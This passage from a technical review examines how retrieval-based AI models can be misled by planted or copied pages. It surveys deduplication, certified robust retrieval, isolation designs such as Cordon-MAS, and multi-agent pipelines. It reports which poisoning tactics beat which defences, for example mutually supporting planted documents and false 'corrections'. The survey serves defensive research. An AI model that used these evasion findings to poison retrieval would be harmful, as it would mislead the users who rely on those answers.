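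A program that only counted votes would treat the first two cases alike, since each has two votes. The formula treats them differently because in one of them, three more sources could have asserted the claim but did not.

Whether a source's silence counts as evidence depends on what the source covers. If a page about emergency contacts doesn't mention ABC Travel Support, that is evidence against the firm, but a page about hotel breakfasts wouldn't mention it anyway. Wu warns that the result may not carry over to retrieval, because a passage the retriever never returned is missing rather than silent. Depending on how silence is treated, the formula can give values from 0.001 to 0.84 for the same two assertions, so the company would have to decide what silence means for each kind of page before using it.

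Wu derived this rule but did not deploy it. The system Wu tested gives each source a hand-set weight of 0, 0.3 or 1, and reports a conclusion when the weights add up to 1. No experiment compared ways of combining the records, but one compared ways of reading the sources to find why a business case had ended as it did. When the model read each source separately, with a summary of the earlier ones, 82% of the reasons it reported were correct, against 65% when it read everything at once. But it found fewer of the true reasons, 46% against 61%. Wu does not treat these differences as established, because the experiment covered only 33 cases.

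### What a copy is worth

The last two rows of the table differ only in where the five reports came from. A copy is certain to repeat the first source's claim whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds. A program that mistook the four copies for separate sources would report near certainty about a claim that is barely more likely than not.

Many related reports fall between a copy and an independent source. Two journalists at the same press conference share a source, but the second may catch something the first misheard. For such cases Wu multiplies the log-evidence from a group of m related sources by

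κ = 1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where ρ is the average correlation between the sources' errors. With ρ = 0 they count in full, and with ρ = 1 the whole group counts as one source. For five assertions and ρ = 0.5, κ is one third and the probability comes to 0.75. This is the formula Kohli used to turn nine judges into about two votes. Wu presents it as an approximation, while Bara shows that it is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and are all equally large and equally correlated. In either case someone has to estimate ρ, which Wu has not done.

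The correction also applies to true pages, because counting copies as separate sources can make the company look safer than it is. If the nine travel pages were independent and each could have named ABC Travel Support, the formula would put the false claim's probability at practically zero. If all nine derive from one page, there is only one source on each side, and the false claim has odds of 0.25 × 4.5 × 0.125 = 0.14, or a probability of about 12%.

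### How models treat copies

Bara measured the effect of ignoring shared origins in more than 20,000 model calls on synthetic documents. Agents reported what a body of evidence showed, and a program estimated a range for the true value by combining their reports as if they were independent. As the number of reports on the same evidence rose from 1 to 32, the share of ranges that contained the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. This drop was smaller when the reports came from more separate bodies of evidence, and it disappeared when there were 16.

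Copies are common in real corpora too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the matching articles. The copies were usually innocent and came from news agency stories, newspapers with the same owner, and syndicated columns.

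The number of reports also mattered in the study's experiment on claims about invented people. The figures below show the share of the 80 false claims that each of the four judges accepted. The note in the fourth column told the judge, correctly, that all the reports were reprints of one story.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
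| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small judges were more likely to accept a claim when its report was copied, and the note did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always accepted a claim after one report, but the note lowered its acceptance to 79% with three copies and to 20% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note most consistently but overcorrected. It accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time, and three reprints of one story should count the same, but with the note it accepted none, not even the true ones. For this model, the note seems to have acted as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. All four models are now old, and the study did not test newer ones.

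Removing copied articles worked better than describing them. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped the articles that a program recognised as copies into "chains", and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. These results are for phi4.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports | Accepted with one report per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
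| Articles reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that agreed on the lie but wrote separately | 62% | 61% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the same program found the reprints for the experiment and grouped them. The second and third rows don't have this problem. Counting sources instead of documents also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had accepted many true claims only because they were repeated.

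### Recognising a shared origin

These results depend on how well a program can tell which reports share a source. Comparing five-word sequences linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. The researchers added a second test, which treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and numbers are missing from the earlier one. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

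It detected 17% of the articles that real journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures that weren't in the source. The articles it missed would still count as separate confirmations.

A detector that catches most copies can still miss one when there are many. If it misses each copy independently with a probability of 8%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and one missed copy is enough to look like a second source. An attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies. In practice the misses clustered on certain articles, which made the detector safer than this calculation suggests.

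A rule that requires two separate chains and uses no judge did badly. On the real articles, it accepted 99% of the lies that two sources had agreed on and rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source.

Similar wording is also generally a poor sign of shared origin. In one of Bara's experiments, changing how reports were written changed the number of groups a deduplication program found by 1.43 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of origins changed it by 0.04. A reliable identifier is a much better sign where one exists, such as the trial registration number that medical papers often give.

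A model can have that identifier and still miscount independent sources. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a claim about the migraine drug erenumab and a paper on a trial called STRIVE. They asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. One was a second STRIVE paper and the other was on a trial called ARISE. The model correctly chose the ARISE paper in all ten calls. In five separate calls, it received the second STRIVE paper and had to assess the evidence as a whole, and each time it marked that paper as independent corroboration. The same happened with a drug for asthma and one for kidney disease, although the model recognised exact repeats as repeats.

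Krishna and colleagues then showed the trial identifiers and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. In two new medical topics, the share of calls in which GPT-5.5 made the mistake fell from four in five to none, and it still gave credit to the trial that really was independent. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. The number of topics is small, and repeated calls on one topic show only how stable the answer is.

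### Grouping records before the model reads them

A program can also do the grouping and give the model one record per source. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four passages from a single source as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Four open models gave the answer those passages supported a probability 10 to 33 percentage points higher when the passages were split into four records. The opposite mistake, merging passages from four sources into one record, lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

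Ordinary retrieval routinely makes one page look like several sources, because it cuts long pages into passages and returns several from the same page. A company can easily fix this by storing each page's identifier with its passages and putting passages from the same page back together before the model reads them.

Some of the measured effect came from formatting, since four records also have more headers and labels than one. With prompts of equal length and an equal number of record slots, the changes shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and 4 of the 16 could have been due to chance. The direction of the effect also varied. In a test with invented products, splitting one advertising campaign into four records helped the advertised product with three models and hurt it with Mistral-7B. When four independent records were merged for Qwen3-8B, their side lost 41 points in one order of presentation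 and gained 50 in the other. Grouping lets the program control what the model receives but not how much that material influences the answer, so Liu and colleagues recommend measuring each model's response.

### Telling the model to count each source once

Grouping documents by source takes some engineering, and giving the model an instruction is easier. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested one such instruction in 2,976 small invented worlds, each with a yes-or-no fact to estimate. Two sources each issued three reports, and any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied δ, the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. At δ = 1, the second and third reports only repeat the first. At δ = 0, the three reports share a source label but err independently, as if three employees of the purchasing department had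 each checked the contract separately.

The researchers had written the rules, so they could calculate the exact probability in every world. Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as 3 independent reports at δ = 0, about 1.7 at δ = 0.3, about 1.3 at δ = 0.6 and 1 at δ = 1. The model's instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source, which is right at δ = 1 but discards evidence at the other three values.

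The table shows how much the instruction reduced the mean squared distance between the model's probability and the exact one. Negative numbers mean the instruction made the answers worse.

| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
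| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Opus and Sol had given almost exactly the right probability without help. They then followed the instruction perfectly, which made their answers wrong by about 20 percentage points in a typical world at δ = 0. Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, so the instruction helped it when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were not. Luna improved at δ = 0 even though it hardly followed the instruction. It had tended to repeat the starting probability regardless of the reports, and the instruction seems to have made it do this less.

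A milder note told the models that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, with the largest loss being 0.0002. It also helped less, improving Haiku's score at δ = 1 by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stronger note.

The prompts stated δ and the reliability of the reports, but a company can't tell the travel assistant how strongly the errors on ten web pages are correlated. With those numbers, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 worlds. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers with a rough verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched it in 319 worlds and Sol in 435. They suggest testing a model with and without the instruction on questions whose answers are known, and keeping the instruction only if it helps. It is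 most likely to help when the corpus is full of reposted text.

### A guarantee against a few bad passages

A different approach accepts that some passages will be bad and limits how much each can do. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the first such system with a mathematical guarantee, called RobustRAG. Its simpler version works as follows:

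1. The program divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, often of one passage each.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
4. The model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing any passage.

A planted passage can spoil only the answer from its own group. The program counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a false name a hundred times in one passage adds at most one to its count.

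Suppose an attacker can insert up to b passages, each pushing a genuine one out of the results. For a multiple-choice question, if the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is more than b votes ahead of the next, nothing the attacker writes can change the outcome. If one of ten retrieved pages is planted and the other nine all name the portal, its lead of nine votes is enough. If five named the portal and four named an older provider, the lead would be one vote and the guarantee would fail. For free text, the program works out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to remain after the count, and has the model answer from each set. If all those answers are correct, the question is certified.

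On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when no passage was corrupted, and the researchers could certify 38%. The ordinary pipeline answered 69% correctly, with no guarantees. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The numbers are dated because the models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but the guarantee does not depend on how clever the attack is.

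It depends on the bound. The evaluation mostly allowed one bad passage in ten, and Xiang and colleagues state that the problem only makes sense while useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. They consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That seems fair for a well-covered topic, but much less so for an airline's escalation line, which hardly anyone else writes about. The original PoisonedRAG experiment used five planted passages for five retrieval slots.

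The bound also counts passages separately even when they come from the same source. The marketing firm that put an invented research topic on five platforms for $14 would count as five. The program therefore still needs information about which passages share an origin, and should put those in the same group.

Even when no passage is planted, reading passages separately can miss answers that need two pages together, as in the earlier example of business trips and training courses, because a group may contain only one of the pages. Larger groups reduce this problem, but each bad passage then spoils more genuine ones. With a single group, RobustRAG is the same as the ordinary pipeline.

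### One party behind every page

Two companies' assistants could retrieve the same ten pages, word for word, all naming ABC Travel Support. At the first company, ten employees each checked the contract and wrote down what they found. At the second, one fraudster wrote all ten pages, varying the style and the details. A program that works only from the text has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output, which is wrong for one of the companies.

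Bara proves more generally that no method that sees only the reports can always distinguish repetition from independent support. Liu and colleagues show that text alone is enough to group records by origin exactly when no two possible situations produce the same text from different origins. A corpus without deliberate deception may come close to meeting this condition, because real copies leave traces, but a party that controls all the visible sources can ensure that it isn't met.

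Comparing the pages therefore cannot expose such a party, however good the model doing the comparison. The fourth row of the phi4 results is a mild case, in which only two sources had agreed on a lie. Removing copies had almost no effect because there were none to remove. Yu and colleagues' auditing model had the same difficulty when the planted documents supported one another.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests judging whether sources are independent by the signals that journalists use, such as who owns an outlet, which agency it credits and how soon one report followed another. For the travel pages, the edit log could show that a single account created all ten in one afternoon. That would be a good reason to distrust them, but it would not show who holds the contract, and an honest travel team might also have written its pages in one afternoon.

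## Keeping raw documents away from the answering model

A company that can't trust its ten retrieved pages could keep all ten away from the answering model. Yu and colleagues propose a rule that no model that writes the final answer may read untrusted text. In their system, Cordon-MAS, another model reads the pages and passes on only short claims. The rule follows from their argument about attention, since a page can't directly influence a model that never receives it.

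Security researchers had already used a similar barrier against hidden instructions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model can use tools but never sees untrusted data, while a second reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An instruction hidden in a web page then reaches only a model that can't carry it out. False claims are harder to contain, because the employee at the airport needs a contact from one of the pages. Some claim therefore has to cross the barrier, and it may be the wrong one.

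### One claim through four roles

Suppose again that nine pages name the Corporate Travel Portal and the tenth names ABC Travel Support. Cordon-MAS handles these pages in four steps, and a language model has a different role in each.

The Extractor is the only model that reads the pages. It also receives the question, and it writes a claim card for each relevant statement, recording an entity, a relation, an object and the source document. For the tenth page, the card might read "emergency provider, is, ABC Travel Support, page 10". In an example from Yu and colleagues, "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes "Coltsfoot, supports, sleep", which removes the appeal to research. The Extractor is instructed not to judge whether a claim is true.

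The Auditor sees the cards but not the pages. It gives each card a risk score

R = I × (1 − S)

where S, for support, is the share of cards about the same entity from other documents that agree with this one. I, for influence, measures how much the answer would change without the card. The system rejects a card if R is above 0.65, sets it aside as uncertain if R is between 0.45 and 0.65, and otherwise certifies it.

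No other page agrees with the card about ABC Travel Support, so S = 0. If removing the card would change the answer a lot, say I = 0.9, then R = 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9, and the system rejects the card. A card from one of the other nine pages agrees with eight of the nine remaining cards. Even with the same influence, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 8/9) = 0.1.

The Gate then reads the certified cards and decides whether they are sufficient, too few or in conflict. Here the cards agree, so the Gate lets the question through. The Synthesizer, the answering model in this design, writes an answer from those cards alone and directs the employee to the portal.

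The score works less well in other cases. The values of I below are illustrative.

| Card | I | S | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC Travel Support, on one page, changes the answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| ABC Travel Support, on one page, hardly affects the answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | Certified |
| ABC Travel Support, on five of the ten pages | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Certified |
| The portal's new phone number, on one page | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |

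A false claim on a single page can pass if the answer doesn't depend on it, even when every other page contradicts it. The Gate may then report a conflict and block a question that nine pages answer correctly. Repeating the false claim makes it more likely to pass, because each copy supports the others and removing one leaves the rest. The true notice about the new phone number gets the same score as the lone false claim, because nothing in the formula separates new information from false information.

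S also counts each document separately, even when several copy the same source. Under Yu and colleagues' matching rule, two cards agree if they have the same entity, the same or a synonymous relation, and objects that share more than half their words. "The portal" and "Corporate Travel Portal" share one word out of four, so two legitimate pages that use these names would not support each other. Pages with the same pasted sentence would match perfectly, so the rule can favor copying over independent reporting.

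It is also unclear how the tested system calculated the score. The published Auditor prompt contains instructions for the language model to estimate S and give an overall risk rating, but it doesn't mention I. It also has a place for "clean reference claims", although Yu and colleagues say elsewhere that the system does not know which documents are clean.

### Results with and without the audit

Yu and colleagues compared Cordon-MAS with an undefended system and four other defences on 50 questions from each of five question sets. The retriever returned ten documents per question, and DeepSeek-Chat filled every role. Of the other defences, one rewords the documents, TrustRAG scores them by how well they agree, RobustRAG answers from separate groups of passages, and the fourth, debate, has several models discuss the documents before answering. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

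| Questions | No defence | Rewording | TrustRAG | Debate | RobustRAG | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 62.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 2.0 |
| Finance | 18.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Web search | 20.9 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Two-document questions | 28.6 | 30.6 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
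| Average | 27.5 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 2.1 |

Cordon-MAS endorsed the planted claim on only 5 of 241 questions. It was also more cautious than most of the others, answering 60% of questions when the documents were clean. The 2% for scientific claims is probably too favourable, because the same version of the system reached 46.9% on another sample of them. It is also unclear how many planted documents each question involved. Yu and colleagues describe one per question, but they count 238 among the documents retrieved for the 50 scientific claims, or nearly five per claim.

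They then removed the Auditor or the Gate to see how much each contributed. The results are averages of two further runs, in which the full system did somewhat worse than in the main test.

| Configuration | Scientific claims | Finance | Natural Questions | Web search | Two-document questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Without the Gate | 31 | 39 | 23 | 19 | 35 | 29 |
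| Without the Auditor | 51 | 57 | 25 | 27 | 43 | 41 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the Auditor matters most, but their results also weaken their main argument. Isolation was fully in force in all three configurations, since the Synthesizer never saw a raw document. Yet without the Auditor, the attack succeeded on 41% of questions, compared with 27.5% for the undefended system in the main test. The system without the Auditor did worse than the undefended one on every set except scientific claims. Without the Gate, the average attack success rate was about the same as with no defence. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different runs, and the undefended rate on scientific claims alone was 43% in one experiment and 65% in another. Still, these results provide no evidence that isolation protects the answer without a good audit.

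Isolation may even have made the Synthesizer easier to mislead. An undefended model can use its own knowledge to reject a planted claim, but the Synthesizer's instructions forbid this. An earlier version of the instructions told it to re-evaluate the claims, but Yu and colleagues replaced this with an instruction to trust the Gate. The change raised the share of clean scientific questions the Synthesizer answered from 58% to 74%, but removed a check that might have caught a false card.

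In the full system, 72% of the planted documents that the retriever returned never reached the Auditor. On average, the retriever returned 151 planted documents per set of questions, and only 42 of them produced a card. The Auditor rejected about 36 of those, and the Gate blocked the questions that contained most of the rest. Some of the early loss is intended, because the Extractor skips statements that don't bear on the question, but some may be failed extraction. Yu and colleagues warn that a better Extractor could let more false claims through.

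### Where the design fails

The most successful attack used several planted documents that supported one another. It got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time and through the whole pipeline 63.3% of the time. (A separate table gives lower attack success rates of 8% and 10%, but Yu and colleagues scaled those from other results instead of judging the answers.) Planted documents with contradictory evidence, meant to confuse the Gate, got past the Auditor 57.3% of the time. Documents that imitated the form of ordinary claims got past it 31.5% of the time.

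Yu and colleagues accept that comparing documents within a corpus can't solve this problem and recommend outside evidence such as provenance or a verified database. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes another layered defence and states a similar limit: its later layers recover the right answer only when planted documents are a minority of those retrieved.

Attacks that framed a false claim as a correction of an older view also worked well. With five such documents per question, they succeeded on 26% of 50 scientific claims and on none of 50 questions from Natural Questions. The 26% was for the Auditor that also judges plausibility from memory, and judging from memory would be little help with the travel company's contracts. With the original Auditor, the rate was 60%, hardly better than the 62% with no defence.

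The loss of usable answers was largest on questions that need several documents. With clean documents, Cordon-MAS answered 79% of the web-search questions but only 40% of the two-document ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the Extractor, which handles each document separately, so it misses conclusions that depend on two. The risk score probably adds to the problem. In the earlier example about training courses, the two cards needed for the answer don't repeat each other, so both have S = 0, and removing either would change the answer. Both can therefore score above 0.65, in which case the Auditor would reject two true claims because the answer depends on each of them.

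All four roles also ran on the same model. Replacing DeepSeek-Chat with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-32B kept the attack success rate between 0% and 6% on two sets of questions, but each run still used one model for all four roles. If the Extractor misreads a page in a way typical of its model, the Auditor may accept the resulting card. Yu and colleagues say that mixing models remains to be tested.

The Extractor is still exposed because it reads every planted word. It is instructed to copy factual statements verbatim where possible, so a card can carry an attacker's wording to the later roles. Shortening a page to a card can also remove evidence against the page. For example, a sentence stating that ABC Travel Support had the contract "until March" might become a card without a date, and the Auditor could not recover the date.

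### Letting a deliberating model read the documents

Ghassabi argued in August 2026 that models able to deliberate can be allowed to read untrusted documents. On this view, the company should give the assistant time to reason about the ten pages instead of hiding them. The assistant would keep the dates, hedges and context that claim cards lose, and it could combine two pages in one argument. This is safe only if deliberation both reveals that a page is doubtful and keeps that page from determining the answer.

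Reasoning does help with some conflicts between documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning on questions with several documents. In 38.4% of the cases where reasoning improved the answer, the version without it had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. This figure covers only the cases where reasoning helped, so it doesn't show how often reasoning resolves a conflict.

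*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on attacks. Agents looked for product recommendations in a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent that encountered an invented brand went on to recommend it.

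| Model and prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, standard prompt | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K3, warning about false pages | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, standard prompt | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, warning about false pages | 43.3% | 23.5% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in all four comparisons, and the agents became better at recognising why the planted evidence was unreliable. But even with both reasoning and a warning, they recommended an invented brand more than a fifth of the time. The invented brands are more like the travel company's supplier than general knowledge is, because no model could have learned in training whether they were any good.

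Apparent corroboration made the agents easier to fool. Bi and colleagues presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, then in a natural-looking review, and finally with ratings, certificates and user feedback. Across ten models that had received the warning, agents looked for and opened an independent page in about 17% of cases at every level. But the checks changed fewer answers when the claim appeared corroborated, and the share of recommendations for the invented brand rose from 28.6% with the bare assertion to 38.6% with apparent corroboration.

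In other tests, reasoning gave no protection. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant, misleading passage to graduate economics problems and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode, though the results don't rule out a modest difference either way. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that reasoning models coped worse than others in most scenarios where tools returned noisy information, often inventing explanations that made the noise seem reasonable. Irrelevant passages and noisy tools differ from planted false claims, so both results bear only indirectly on Ghassabi's position.

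*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about models noticing a problem without acting on it. Pradhan and Goley showed models a message thread in which four sources gave different estimates, for example of how many customers a company keeps. One source backed its estimate with a statistic that its own study could not have produced, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample. When that source alone disagreed with the others, the impossible statistic increased its influence about 74% as much as a valid one did.

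The models could often recognise the problem when they saw the claim by itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible margin of error every time. In the thread, that model questioned the figure in only 15.4% of its reasoning records, and in 65% of those it still gave credence to the source. The same failure appeared with reasoning on or off. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

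Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that it produced general distrust, because models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. With the checklist, Opus did discriminate between the two, although its reliance on valid statistics also fell considerably. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate completely, its reliance fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones.

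This experiment supports checking claims one at a time, before a model has to combine them. It doesn't support the Auditor in Cordon-MAS as such, because the Auditor compares many cards at once, and a card might omit the statistic that gives the source away.

### What each position assumes

Yu and colleagues must assume that the Extractor can read hostile text and still produce accurate cards, that each card makes sense outside its page, and that planted documents won't support one another too well. Ghassabi's position avoids these assumptions but requires a model whose answer reliably reflects the doubts it raises. Neither the models Bi and colleagues tested nor those Pradhan and Goley tested met this requirement.

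That second requirement may become easier to meet as models improve. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded against the debate, whose participants read the raw documents, on 8% of scientific claims and 6% of questions from Natural Questions. It succeeded against Cordon-MAS on 4% and 6%, so the isolation rule made almost no difference there. Each set had 50 questions, so the gap on scientific claims is two answers. On DeepSeek-Chat, that gap was much larger, with the attack succeeding on 24% of scientific claims against the debate and 2% against Cordon-MAS.

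But better reasoning would not remove the need for evidence. If all ten pages name ABC Travel Support, the Auditor finds that they agree, and a deliberating model has no contrary evidence to consider, because neither design includes the supplier list.

### What was separated and what moved to another model

Ordinary software can enforce part of the Cordon-MAS design, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to ignore doubtful pages. A program decides which text goes into the Synthesizer's prompt, and a developer can check the records to confirm that no raw page got in. The program can also calculate R, apply the threshold and block an answer when the Gate finds too little evidence.

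Other models now make the judgements. The Extractor decides what a page claims, the Auditor decides which claims to believe, and the Gate decides whether those claims answer the question. The false sentence about ABC Travel Support no longer reaches the Synthesizer directly, but if the other three models make a mistake, it arrives as a certified claim that the Synthesizer is instructed to trust.

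Yu and colleagues take their approach from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which a system labels data by its source and follows the labels wherever the data goes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), when a language model combines several sources, its output currently has to keep the labels of all of them. A claim card written from an untrusted page is therefore still untrusted. The system can make an exception, called endorsement, and treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Certification by the Auditor and the Gate is an endorsement, and it is only as reliable as the models that grant it.

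A company can rely less on those models by restricting what the Extractor may pass on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which an isolated model reads untrusted data and has to answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit of influence from the data, and a choice from a fixed list can carry a limited amount, but free text can carry any amount. Claim cards contain free text, so a card can hold "ABC Travel Support" as easily as the name of the portal.

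Restricting the answer's format is not enough, because even with one bit the Extractor can wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether ABC Travel Support is the official provider. The company also has to choose the permitted answers well. If the Extractor could only pick from three firms on the purchasing department's supplier list, the tenth page might lead it to pick the wrong one, but it could not send the employee to a firm without a contract.

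## Dividing the work among specialised agents

The four roles in Cordon-MAS differ both in their instructions and in what each one may read. Developers use "specialisation" for both differences, and also for giving each agent its own documents. These are three separate design choices, and they protect against different things.

### Roles, documents and access rights

If the travel company divides the work by role, every agent gets the same ten pages with different instructions. One agent summarises the pages, another looks for contradictions and a third writes the answer. A role such as "You are the fact-checker" is still a prompt instruction, so this is prompt governance spread over several model calls. Assigning the role may make a model examine the pages more closely, but the fact-checker has no more information about the contract than the summariser.

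If the company divides the work by document, each agent reads only some of the pages, so the wording of the tenth page can directly influence only the agent that reads it. But no agent can notice that the pages disagree until the agents exchange results, and that exchange can also spread the false claim.

Dividing the work by access rights means software limits what each agent can reach, as Cordon-MAS does with raw pages. Access rights can also add evidence if the company lets one agent query the purchasing department's supplier list. Giving agents different instructions for the same ten pages, or dividing the pages among agents, cannot add evidence.

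### Systems built for noisy retrieval

The case for dividing the work comes mostly from research on noisy retrieval, where many retrieved documents are irrelevant. A model that reads twenty passages at once may overlook the one that matters, and several agents sharing the work might find it more reliably.

*MAIN-RAG* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three roles. A predictor answers the question from each document separately. A judge then scores each document's relevance to the question and to the answer the predictor drew from it. The program drops documents that score below the average for that question, and a final predictor answers from the rest.

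*MASS-RAG* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same documents to three agents. One summarises them, one copies out the sentences relevant to the question, and one explains how facts in different documents fit together. A synthesis agent combines the results.

WinnowRAG, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, divides the work by document. A program sorts the retrieved documents by content into ten groups, and a different agent answers from each group. A critic model then decides over several rounds which agents are wrong. The program removes those agents but keeps any of their documents that resemble a remaining agent's.

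All three systems improved accuracy without extra training. The table gives the range of gains across question sets, in percentage points. MAIN-RAG and MASS-RAG are compared with ordinary retrieval, and WinnowRAG with the best other untrained method.

| System | Gain with Llama 3 8B | Gain with another model |
|---|---|---|
| MAIN-RAG | 1.0 to 6.3 | 1.6 to 3.4 (Mistral 7B) |
| MASS-RAG | 2.4 to 23.1 | 0.9 to 2.1 (Qwen3 8B) |
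| WinnowRAG | 2.5 to 5.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 (Llama 3 70B) |

The 23-point gain came from a multiple-choice science test on which ordinary retrieval had scored lower than no retrieval, so there was a large loss to make up. MASS-RAG gained much less with the newer Qwen3, and WinnowRAG gained less with the larger Llama. All of these models are now old, so a company using a current one should probably expect gains nearer the bottom of these ranges.

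It is also unclear how much dividing the work contributed. In MASS-RAG, the synthesis agent clearly beat the best single role in only one of four comparisons. With Mistral, it scored slightly lower than the summariser alone on trivia questions (73.6% against 73.8%) and lower than the agent that connected facts on questions about obscure subjects (60.9% against 62.4%). WinnowRAG has better evidence for its design, because accuracy fell on every question set when the researchers removed the rounds of criticism.

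None of the three studies planted false documents, and their only noise was what the retriever returned by mistake. The page about ABC Travel Support is relevant to the question, so a filter for irrelevant pages would probably keep it. MAIN-RAG's judge could even favour it, because if the predictor reads this tenth page and answers "ABC Travel Support", the judge would then find the page relevant to that answer.

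WinnowRAG might handle copied pages better, because it would tend to group similar pages under one agent, so that five copies count only once. The critic would still have to choose between that agent and the others.

### Four designs and one planted passage

Korn tested designs like these against planted documents, using GPT-5-mini in every role. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the retriever could find a document with the right answer. Korn added one false passage per question. In one condition, it was an ordinary passage in the style of an encyclopedia. In the other, it was crafted to match the question closely and to describe sources with the right answer as out of date.

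Besides the plain pipeline, Korn tested three designs. One was a single agent that could search repeatedly. Another was MADAM-RAG, a debate design with one agent for each of ten documents. In the last, recursive reading, the model gets a very large set of passages, writes short programs to search and divide it, and calls copies of itself on the parts.

The attack success rates below cover only questions that the design had answered correctly when nothing was planted. All figures are percentages.

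| Design | Correct with nothing planted | Attack success, crafted passage | Attack success, ordinary passage | Same, when the passage was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 92.0 | 81.9 | 30.7 | 49.3 |
| Single searching agent | 92.4 | 43.8 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| One-agent-per-document debate | 56.6 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 44.7 |
| Recursive reading | 91.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

Against ordinary false passages, the single searching agent did much better than ten agents with one document each. It took a median of 11.0 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the plain pipeline. Korn suggests that repeated searching works like an informal majority vote, because each search tends to bring up more genuine passages. Recursive reading did best against the crafted passage, but it took 79.5 seconds. Because it read so much, it also came across the ordinary false passage on about 94.5% of questions,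 while the others retrieved it on about 61.5%.

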